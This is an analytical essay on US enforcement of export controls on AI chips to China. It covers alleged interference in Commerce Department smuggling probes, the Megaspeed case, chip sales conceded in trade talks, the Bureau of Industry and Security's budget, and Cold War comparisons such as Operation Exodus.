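The broadest allegation comes from CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on December 3, 2026. According to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), which quotes the CBS report, dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and Commerce investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

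CBS attributes the account to insiders, including at least one unnamed former official, who said "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick's spokesperson told CBS the allegations were "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* had reported similar complaints from former officials, who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The two reports may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Former employees may also hold grudges, although they are the most likely to know what happened to a case.

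Case files could settle much of this by showing when agents asked to take a step, who refused, and what reason they gave. Nobody has published such files, so the claim about dozens of cases remains an allegation.

Some investigations continued that year, with BIS agents working on the Supermicro, Hao Global and Tampa cases. Dozens of others could still have stalled without showing up in the bureau's caseload figures, because three dozen would be only about 1% of its roughly 3,450 open cases.

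Taking a case to the FBI has advantages because its agents have fewer cases each and Lutnick has no authority over them. But the FBI cannot put a company on the Entity List, impose a civil penalty or take away a firm's right to export. If Commerce officials would not use those powers, a case could go ahead only as a criminal prosecution, which requires more proof and usually takes longer.

### The Megaspeed investigation

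The public knows most about the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that BIS suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments published their account in a joint statement on November 17, 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited it with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

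The New York Times had given a less flattering account of the transfer eight days earlier, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the newspaper, Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book.

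A company's lawyers often talk to investigators. The agents were alarmed because Teter had invoked their superior, according to article passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. The newspaper's sources said the government moved the case to the Justice Department to avoid that risk.

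On this account, the transfer was an attempt to save the investigation. The account does not show that Kessler wanted to stop the investigation, and some officials thought he might have inadvertently exposed himself to accusations of undue influence. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Commerce official denied that senior staff had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. The joint statement doesn't mention Teter's email or explain why Commerce could not continue its own work alongside a criminal case.

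The evidence that Commerce was slow to list Megaspeed is stronger. The department put the company on its trade blacklist in the second half of November 2026, about 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed's offices. BIS had listed Sophgo within three months of the discovery of TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor. BIS could act without a criminal conviction in both cases.

Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both suggested that Commerce was responsible for the delay. Bessent said on CNBC that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). His statement carries more weight than the anonymous accounts because he spoke publicly and his department took part in the discussions. Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed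 export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026), a compiled record of the case. He may only have been speculating.

Prosecutors sometimes want a listing delayed so that it doesn't alert a suspect. That reason is weak here, because BIS had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. With a listing, every other supplier would have known to stop too. But Nvidia's decision in June 2025 had closed the main channel for new chips, so the delay may have let few more through.

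Singapore also asked the Justice Department and the FBI for assistance in September 2025 and later said that it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. That complaint concerns Justice rather than Lutnick's Commerce Department, which suggests that moving a case out of Commerce did not guarantee quick progress.

The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026, and the company denies wrongdoing.

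### What Congress is investigating

The main obstacle appears to have been money. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the authority to restrict chip exports and investigate violations. The Biden administration requested about $222 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2024 and $223 million for 2025, but Congress held its funding at about $191 million in both years. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, noted that BIS had only one export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress was not solely responsible for the shortage, since even the administration's requests were small by the standards of national security spending.

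The Senate Banking Committee's inquiry is the furthest along. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, invited Lutnick to a public hearing on December 10, 2026. Lutnick withdrew, then agreed to a sworn interview on December 17 after Scott threatened to compel him to appear (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The committee first planned to hold the interview in private, but after further negotiations Lutnick committed to testify publicly on the same date.

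The committee heard testimony from Jensen Huang on December 3 and, the same day, authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear. Thom Tillis, a Republican, made the motion, and Lotz and Pantazi report that nobody audibly opposed it. The vote shows that senators of both parties take the allegations seriously, but it is not a finding that the allegations are true. A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air", and Trump said Lutnick would do very well.

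At the December 3 hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had testified to Congress the day before that Nvidia had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before their publication. According to Kim, Teter also testified that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult companies about technical rules, but a Chinese buyer with an early draft could stockpile chips before a restriction took effect. BIS had refused to delay its 2022 rule for that reason.

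House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce affected the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). They are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. After the CBS report, Democratic Representative Jared Moskowitz called for the House Judiciary Committee to start its own inquiry in January 2027. None of these inquiries had published a conclusion by early December 2026.

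### Chip controls in the trade talks

The administration made its trade-offs over chip sales openly, so they are easier to judge than the alleged interference. In July 2025, three months after restricting sales of the H20 to China, it promised to grant licences for those sales. Lutnick said the change was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and he described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

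The reversal made the investigators' work harder. Chinese companies had bought H20s legally for more than a year, so finding one in China did not show that anyone had broken the law. An agent would have to establish when the chip left the seller and whether it had a licence. An unlicensed shipment in June was still an offence after the policy changed, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury to take it seriously even though the government had begun approving sales of the same chip weeks later.

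The April restriction gave smugglers new customers among companies that could no longer legally buy H20s. The summer licences took some of that business away. They had less effect on the trade in H100s and B200s, which were much better for training models and remained banned.

In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter in which the restriction began. The government's share of that amount would have been $690 million, more than three times the annual budget of BIS. Actual sales stayed small because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

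The government's share of the sales revenue gave it a financial reason to approve sales, although also one to catch smugglers, who pay nothing. But taking a share does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. An American official who asked Malaysia to stop a shipment on security grounds now had to explain why Washington would allow similar sales for a fee.

Trade talks also affected the Entity List. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that BIS had been told to avoid tough measures against China during the negotiations. BIS still listed 23 organisations in China that September. But delaying the listing of a known offender directly weakens enforcement, because each supplier then has to spot the risk for itself, and a front company can go from one seller to the next until one accepts the order.

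In late September BIS tried to close a larger gap with a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Soon afterwards China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, the United States suspended the rule for a year.

The suspension mattered less for AI chips than for other goods because the 2023 chip rules already covered any buyer with a Chinese parent, and because smugglers' front companies tend to have owners with no visible link to a listed company. But a listed company could again buy chipmaking equipment and ordinary electronics through a subsidiary that BIS had not named.

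These decisions had almost nothing to do with the enforcement budget. BIS had already written the ownership rule when the White House gave it up, and it could have listed more companies with its existing staff. The White House may have had good reasons, because American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need Chinese rare earths. But it was treating export controls as one interest among several, which it would give up in exchange for a large enough concession.

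### Selling the H200

The December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 went much further. By BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Trump said the government would take 25% of the revenue. BIS didn't change its licensing rules until January 2026, so in 2025 the decision could affect the trade only by changing people's expectations.

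Until then, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that someone had broken American law. Once the government licenses some sales, investigators have to find out whether the chip was part of an approved shipment. They can do this with serial numbers, but only if the seller keeps accurate records and someone in China lets an inspector see the machine. BIS would also have to check that approved buyers did not pass chips on to military laboratories, and such checks are harder in China than in Singapore.

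Legal sales should reduce demand for smuggled H200s, although perhaps not by much. Nvidia would have to charge a third more to keep the same income per chip after paying the 25% share. Smuggled chips had sold at a median of 1.3 times the suggested price, so legal and smuggled H200s could cost about the same. A buyer with a choice would probably prefer a legal chip with a warranty. Smugglers would keep the customers who could not get approval and could move to Blackwell chips, which Trump had not offered to China.

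The announcement may also have weakened deterrence. A smuggler caught with H200s could still go to prison, since the law in force at the time of shipment applies. But the President had just said that China could have the chip, so anyone deciding whether to take an order in December 2025 may have underestimated that risk.

### Kessler's defence

Trump officials argue that they enforced the controls more strongly than Biden's did. In May 2025, when Lutnick was already in charge, the administration made what was then the largest budget request in the bureau's history, including money for 193 more special agents. The request is some evidence that Lutnick was not trying to stop investigations, but a department can want more agents in general and still interfere with a few sensitive cases.

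In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that penalties before Trump's second term had been "anemic" and that officials had been rubber-stamping licences, even for companies on the Entity List. He said businesses had come to see penalties as a cost of doing business. He reported that BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 the bureau had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

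BIS's fines did rise in 2025, but the "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration" claimed in the joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce compares 2025 only with 2024, a weak year. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million, almost as much as its total for 2025. That fine and the 2024 total alone bring Biden's four-year average to at least $79 million, so the 2025 total was at most about four times the average.

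Kessler's $324 million probably includes criminal penalties as well as administrative ones. The two civil settlements he named from 2026, with Applied Materials and Bosch, total $288 million. If they made up most of the administrative penalties by July, the equivalent figure for 2025 was about $144 million, and much of the rest of the $324 million came from cases that the Justice Department took to court.

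The settlements Kessler named concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and microelectronics and car software, not smuggled AI chips. Large fines on well-known companies may encourage other sellers to check their customers, which could reduce chip smuggling indirectly. But the settlements don't show what happened to the investigations CBS described, which concerned Nvidia chips.

The prosecutions are better evidence for the administration. The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. US prosecutors had announced no AI chip smuggling cases under Biden. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as older investigations matured, and the Megaspeed investigation, which the statement credits to Lutnick's department, began in 2024. Still, prosecutors chose to bring these cases, and some of the cases embarrassed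 a major American company.

The number of prosecutions cannot settle the dispute over Lutnick. If Commerce investigators took stalled cases to the FBI, as CBS reported, charges could rise even while Commerce held its own agents back. A better test would compare how many civil cases and Entity List proposals BIS agents recommended in 2025 with how many their superiors approved. Senators could ask Lutnick for those numbers on December 17.

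### Restraint under Biden

Biden's officials also held back, although no comparable public account accuses his Commerce Secretary of stopping chip-smuggling investigations. The clearest sign of their restraint is that BIS relied on voluntary cooperation and had never penalised a company for ignoring warning signs. A test case would have needed a few lawyers and officials willing to risk losing in court.

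More staff would have made such a case easier, because an agent with 23 cases has little time to collect the emails and sales records that show what a company ignored. But BIS could have prioritized one strong case. Its failure to do so for years suggests that officials also wanted to keep companies cooperative, and that a larger budget alone would not have changed this.

Diplomacy sometimes slowed Biden's controls too. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the State Department had delayed several measures against China, including tighter licensing rules for Huawei, to limit the damage to relations after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States early that year. In August 2023, days before Raimondo visited Beijing, BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from its Unverified List. BIS had a good reason to remove them, since China had allowed the inspections.

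This restraint had a limit. In October 2023, weeks before a planned meeting between Biden and Xi, BIS banned the A800 and H800. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. Biden's officials delayed some measures for diplomatic reasons, but they did not offer China better AI chips as part of a trade deal.

During Biden's years, a lack of resources explains more of the failure to catch smugglers than a lack of permission does. It especially explains the scarcity of inspections in Southeast Asia and the poor databases, but it can't explain everything. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 on a frozen budget, so its agents could find a major suspect even when understaffed. The visit to Megaspeed's offices came in June 2025, when BIS had no more money than the year before.

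## What can an enforcement budget show about a government's resolve?

Spending is better evidence of what a government cares about than speeches are. An official can say that the country must win the AI race whether or not they believe it, but hiring another hundred agents takes money that other officials wanted for something else. However, a small budget can also result from a slow Congress, a distracted agency, or officials who doubted that more agents would help.

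### Judging people by their choices

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 as a way to study shoppers without asking them what they felt. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they presumably prefer the one they bought. The inference works only if the shopper knew about the other basket and made the choice themselves.

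The United States could afford more enforcement. For about $95 million a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have reduced its investigators' caseloads to the top of the range at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. That sum is roughly 0.1% of the $82.5 billion bill that contains the bureau's budget. Officials knew they could spend more, since BIS told Congress in 2022 that its enforcement branch was far too small, but no single person decided against it.

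Suppose one official had controlled the budget, valued keeping the AI lead at V dollars, and thought the extra agents would reduce the chance of losing it by r. The official should spend the $95 million if r × V is larger than that. This requires an r of only about 1 in 10,000 if V is $1 trillion, or about 1 in 100 if V is $10 billion. An official who refuses to spend must think that r × V is less than $95 million, but an outsider can't tell whether they care little about the lead or think that more agents would catch almost nobody.

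Officials had little evidence for estimating r. GAO (1993) could not measure how well the government enforced its export controls in the early 1990s, because nobody knew how many illegal exports went undetected. Thirty years later, nobody knew how many illegal exports of AI chips went undetected either.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists who study threats between countries face a similar problem because governments sometimes bluff. Trager (2024) explains in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that a threat is more credible when making it requires a sacrifice, because a government with little resolve might not be willing to make that sacrifice. Between bitter rivals, a threat that requires no sacrifice may have no effect.

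*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, and that money is spent whatever happens later. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that people at home will punish them if they break it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

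The official warnings about AI did little to commit leaders to act. Voters can punish a leader for failing to enforce a ban only if they can see the failure, and most of the chip smuggling was secret until 2025. A published rule is a somewhat stronger commitment because a government has to withdraw it in public, but the Trump administration still rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it.

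Enforcement spending is a sunk cost, since the government can't recover an agent's salary if the controls fail. It also makes the controls more likely to work. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army also costs money whatever happens and improves the odds of winning a war. In his model, governments can still sometimes bluff by mobilising. By the same reasoning, a large enforcement budget would not prove that a government was determined.

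Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which both sunk costs and tied hands could make a signal more credible when the costs were high. But $95 million is very little for the US government. Spending it would have been weak evidence of resolve, because even a half-hearted administration could have done so. Not spending it is stronger evidence of a lack of resolve, because a determined administration would have had little reason to refuse.

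A budget request is stronger evidence of resolve than a speech, because the White House has to make room for it in the President's budget. It is weaker evidence than actual spending, because the government spends nothing if Congress rejects it. The $303 million request for 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than spending that amount would have been. The small requests for 2024 and 2025 are more informative, since the White House chose them itself, although legal spending caps may have limited the 2025 request.

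### Six explanations for a small budget

The table lists the main explanations and how well each fits the evidence under Biden and in Trump's first year back in office.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it | Fit, 2022–2024 | Fit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials did not think time was short | Small requests and no emergency measures | Large requests, borrowed agents or emergency money for chips | Good | Mixed |
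| Some officials thought so, but the people who controlled the money did not | Ambitious proposals that the White House or Congress cut | Small proposals from the officials who were worried | Good | Good |
| Officials thought so, but budgets move slowly | A large increase at the first opportunity | Small requests after that opportunity, or quick money for other causes | Poor | Mixed |
| Officials relied on rules and on companies to police themselves | Rules and listings that grow much faster than inspections | Inspections that grow as fast as the rules | Good | Mixed |
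| Russia came first | New money and staff that go mainly to Russia cases | Little growth in chip enforcement after the rush of Russia work | Good at first, then poor | Poor |
| Commercial aims won | Officials who ease controls to protect sales or trade deals | Officials who accept large losses for American companies | Poor | Good |

The first explanation fits the Biden years partly because Biden's officials had not yet said publicly that the next few years would be decisive. They requested two new enforcement posts in March 2023 and seven in March 2024, as one would expect if they foresaw a long competition. The Trump administration requested 226 in 2025, which suggests more urgency, but it also agreed to allow sales of better chips to China.

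Some people in the government were more worried than its budget requests suggest. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, expected extremely capable AI within a few years, but he did not write BIS's budget. In 2024 the White House requested less than half of the increase that BIS told Congress it needed. Supporters of stronger enforcement had therefore lost much of the increase inside the executive branch before Congress rejected the rest. For 2026 the White House supported them, and senators made most of the cuts.

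The slow budget process explains a delay of months better than a delay of years. Congress approved the Ukraine money within three weeks of the invasion, partly because it could attach the emergency funds to that year's regular spending law, which was about to pass. It had similar opportunities to fund chip enforcement. On December 23, 2022, eleven weeks after the chip rule, it passed the 2023 spending law, which gave BIS less than the White House had requested before the rule existed. In April 2024 it passed a $95 billion emergency package for Ukraine, Israel and American partners in Asia, but BIS's budget stayed at $191 million.

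The comparison with Ukraine is harsh in one respect, because a televised invasion puts far more pressure on Congress than chip smuggling does. BIS also planned badly for the long term. Its officials told GAO that unpredictable funding and a focus on other sources, such as the Ukraine money, discouraged them from forecasting their needs beyond the next annual request. An agency that plans this way is unlikely to have a large proposal ready when an opportunity comes.

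BIS's workload figures support the fourth explanation. In 2023 it added 465 parties to the Entity List, 151% more than in 2013, according to GAO. End-use checks rose by only 46% over the same decade, and enforcement posts by about as much. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that the government needed new rules less than it needed to carry out its existing ones consistently. The article describes enforcement as reactive, because officials mostly investigated violations after the chips had gone.

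A government that had deliberately chosen to rely on companies would have punished a careless one to deter the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had never punished a seller for ignoring warning signs, so its reliance on companies looks more like habit than a deliberate choice.

The war in Ukraine kept the bureau busy in 2022 and 2023, but it does not explain why the White House requested so few people afterwards. The bureau needed more staff to handle both the war and the chip rule than to handle either alone. By early 2024, the temporary Ukraine money was about to expire, and the chip rule was well over a year old.

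Commercial aims explain little before 2025. Biden's officials banned the A800 and H800 a year after Nvidia designed them to comply with the first rule. A government that put sales first would be unlikely to do that. Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200 fit a commercial explanation much better, as would the alleged interference by Commerce officials in 2025, if Congress confirms it.

### Operation Exodus

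The United States faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union bought and stole Western technology for its armed forces. The Reagan administration called the losses a "hemorrhage", according to PBS's *Technology Piracy* (1983). In 1981 the US Customs Service started Operation Exodus, a programme to stop illegal exports of weapons and sensitive technology.

Customs began by searching far more outgoing cargo. It had previously made only token inspections, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Customs seized 196 shipments worth $9 million in calendar year 1981, and 765 worth about $56 million in fiscal year 1982, when it detained 2,481. The increase shows that a government can change what its officers do within about a year. American prosecutors did not announce an AI chip smuggling case until August 2025,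 about 34 months after the chip rule. Building a prosecution takes longer than seizing a shipment, but nearly three years is still a long gap.

The seizures are better evidence of effort than of success. Customs released about 70% of the shipments it detained, and the study could not determine how many seizures involved smuggling rather than paperwork mistakes. *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* (Geran and Weinrod, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimated illegal exports of critical technology at around $1.6 billion in 1980. That is nearly 30 times the value of the 1982 seizures, although much of the trade passed through other Western countries, where American inspectors could not search it.

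GAO's spending figures for Exodus, all in 1992 dollars, start in 1988, so they can't show how quickly money arrived at the beginning.

| | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs investigations of weapons exports | $17.7 million | $20.1 million |
| Customs investigations of other illegal exports, mainly civilian technology with military uses | $15.7 million | $12.0 million |
| Customs agents' working time on both | 273 staff-years | 234 staff-years |
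| Commerce Department enforcement | $11.9 million | $12.4 million |

The table leaves out the cost of cargo inspectors, 130 of whom worked on exports. Excluding that cost, Customs and Commerce together spent about $28 million in 1988 enforcing controls on civilian technology. That is about $62 million in 2024 prices, less than the $86 million that Export Enforcement alone received in 2024. So the government was spending at least as much on this work in 2024 as it had near the end of the Cold War.

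However, the same money probably bought less. CSIS notes that many of the technologies controlled in the Cold War were large and changed slowly, and that American exports to the Soviet Union were mostly grain. An inspector could suspect almost any advanced machine bound for Moscow. Chips are small, and today's inspectors have to find them in an enormous legal trade with Asia.

Exodus also shows that an agency's total budget can be a misleading measure of resolve. At an April 1982 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Fiscal Year 1983 Budget for Customs Service, International Trade Commission* (1982), Senator Bob Dole said that the proposed Customs budget would cut the agency's staff by 15%. The administration was therefore proposing to shrink Customs in the first year of its campaign against Soviet smuggling.

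Commerce's enforcement office was worse off. Senate investigators concluded in 1982 that it was "flagrantly short of resources", and the department's own inspector general wrote that Commerce seemed to put promoting trade ahead of controlling it. Commerce responded by moving money from other offices to enforcement and opening two field offices in California, according to *Technology and East-West Trade*. But later in the decade Congress authorised about 30 more enforcement posts than the department had filled, and the posts never received funding. The Reagan administration would not have seemed very worried about Soviet smuggling to someone who looked only at Commerce, even though Customs officers were searching cargo at the ports.

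Looking only at BIS could lead to a similar mistake with AI chips. Exodus took up about 8% of Customs' investigative time in 1992. Homeland Security Investigations, which inherited that work, has more than 6,000 special agents. If they spent the same share of their time on export cases, that would equal about 480 full-time agents, more than three times the number of criminal investigators at BIS. Nobody can calculate the government's total effort without knowing how much time HSI agents spend on chips.

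### Whose resolve?

Revealed preference works best for one person with one budget, but a government is made up of people who disagree. For 2026, Congress gave BIS an amount between what a House subcommittee and a Senate committee had backed. That amount may not have been anyone's first choice, so it shows what lawmakers could agree on rather than what any of them wanted.

One way is to judge each institution by what it controlled. The White House decided what to request, Congress decided how much to provide, and Commerce decided which companies to penalise. By that standard, the White House was responsible for the small staffing requests for 2024 and 2025, and Congress for refusing most of the posts requested for 2026.

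Treating the government as a whole makes sense for other purposes. For example, a smuggler deciding whether to take an order cares about the chance of getting caught, regardless of which committee blocked the money.

### The cost to American companies

The chip controls cost far more than the enforcement budget, but companies bore most of the cost. The August 2022 restrictions on the A100 and H100 put about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales for one quarter at risk, more than five times Export Enforcement's funding for that fiscal year. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, equal to about 64 years of Export Enforcement funding at $86 million a year.

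CSIS says that besides Nvidia, other American and allied makers of chips and chipmaking equipment lost substantial revenue, which would have helped pay for research. They also reportedly found it harder to follow what Chinese companies were doing, because they had fewer staff and customers in China. Officials who accept such losses to a strategic industry must want something in return.

The early controls cost Nvidia much less than the $400 million a quarter in sales they put at risk, because the company soon offered China the slower A800 and H800 and demand from other customers was growing fast. The H20 restriction cost more because Nvidia had already built chips for Chinese customers, but the administration began to reverse it within months.

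Officials also lose less by imposing costs on a company than by spending their own agency's money. The government does lose some tax revenue. If a company loses $1.6 billion of sales a year and half of that would have been profit, a 21% corporate tax would have raised $168 million, almost twice Export Enforcement's budget. Exporters can also cause political trouble for officials. *Technology and East-West Trade* examined a proposal to insure companies against losses from export controls and warned that it might encourage more controls by removing businesses' reason to object.

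Heavy losses for companies do not show that a control worked. In the 1980s the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand lost an $8 million contract to supply a truck engine assembly line to a Soviet factory, and the Soviet Union ordered replacement equipment from a division of Fiat. Ingersoll-Rand then abandoned other deals worth $60 million because it could no longer insure them. The Reagan administration said the controls delayed Soviet engine production, but several hundred Americans lost their jobs.

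The losses are good evidence that Biden's officials were serious about denying China the best chips, but they also make the small enforcement budget harder to understand. Every smuggled chip reduces the benefit of the controls, while American companies still lose the legal sale. A government that had accepted billions of dollars in possible losses had a strong reason to spend another $95 million on enforcing the controls.

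### Were the leaks small enough to ignore?

Controls can slow China down even if some chips get through. CSIS reports that the first controls caused price rises and job losses in China's chip industry. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power China added in 2024 for training models. If that is right, Chinese developers got most of their new capacity from legal or domestic chips, and an official could reasonably think the controls were working well enough.

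The case for more funding depends on what another $95 million would have achieved. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out to about 233,000 smuggled chips a year. If the extra agents this money paid for had stopped a tenth of them, each chip stopped would have cost about $4,000, far less than its price of roughly $30,000. If smugglers moved only 25,000 chips a year and agents stopped the same share, the cost would have been $38,000 per chip, more than its price. Officials therefore had a better excuse for not spending the money if they believed the low estimates.

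Delay also reduces the value of enforcement. CSIS considers chip controls a short-term measure because China is spending heavily to replace foreign technology and has already made rapid progress. If CSIS is right, smuggled chips mattered most in the first few years, before China could make good substitutes, which was also when BIS had the fewest agents.

### Disbelief or incapacity?

A budget can stay frozen because a government does not care or because it is unable to act. A frozen budget is stronger evidence of weak resolve if a determined government would probably have got the money. Suppose someone initially thinks the government is as likely to be determined as not. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

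| | Chance of a large increase if determined | Chance if not determined | Probability of determination after no increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets respond quickly | 70% | 20% | 27% |
| Budgets respond slowly | 30% | 10% | 44% |

When a budget has had little time to change, the lack of an increase is only weak evidence against resolve. That was probably the situation in late 2022, two months after the chip rule. By early 2025 the White House had sent Congress two budgets since the rule, so the lack of an increase would have been stronger evidence.

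In fiscal year 2023, Export Enforcement was still filling its new posts, so BIS could not have used a much larger budget right away. A year later, it had filled more than 90 percent of them. After that, more money would have paid for more agents, though they would still have needed training.

Measures that needed few staff are a better way to tell whether an agency lacked resolve or only staff. A determined but understaffed agency would start with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took some, such as threatening to list Chinese companies that it could not inspect. But until January 2025 it let foundries rely on customers' own descriptions of their chips, and by mid-2025 it still did not require companies to report resales of large numbers of chips. Changing either policy would have put most of the work on companies rather than on BIS agents.
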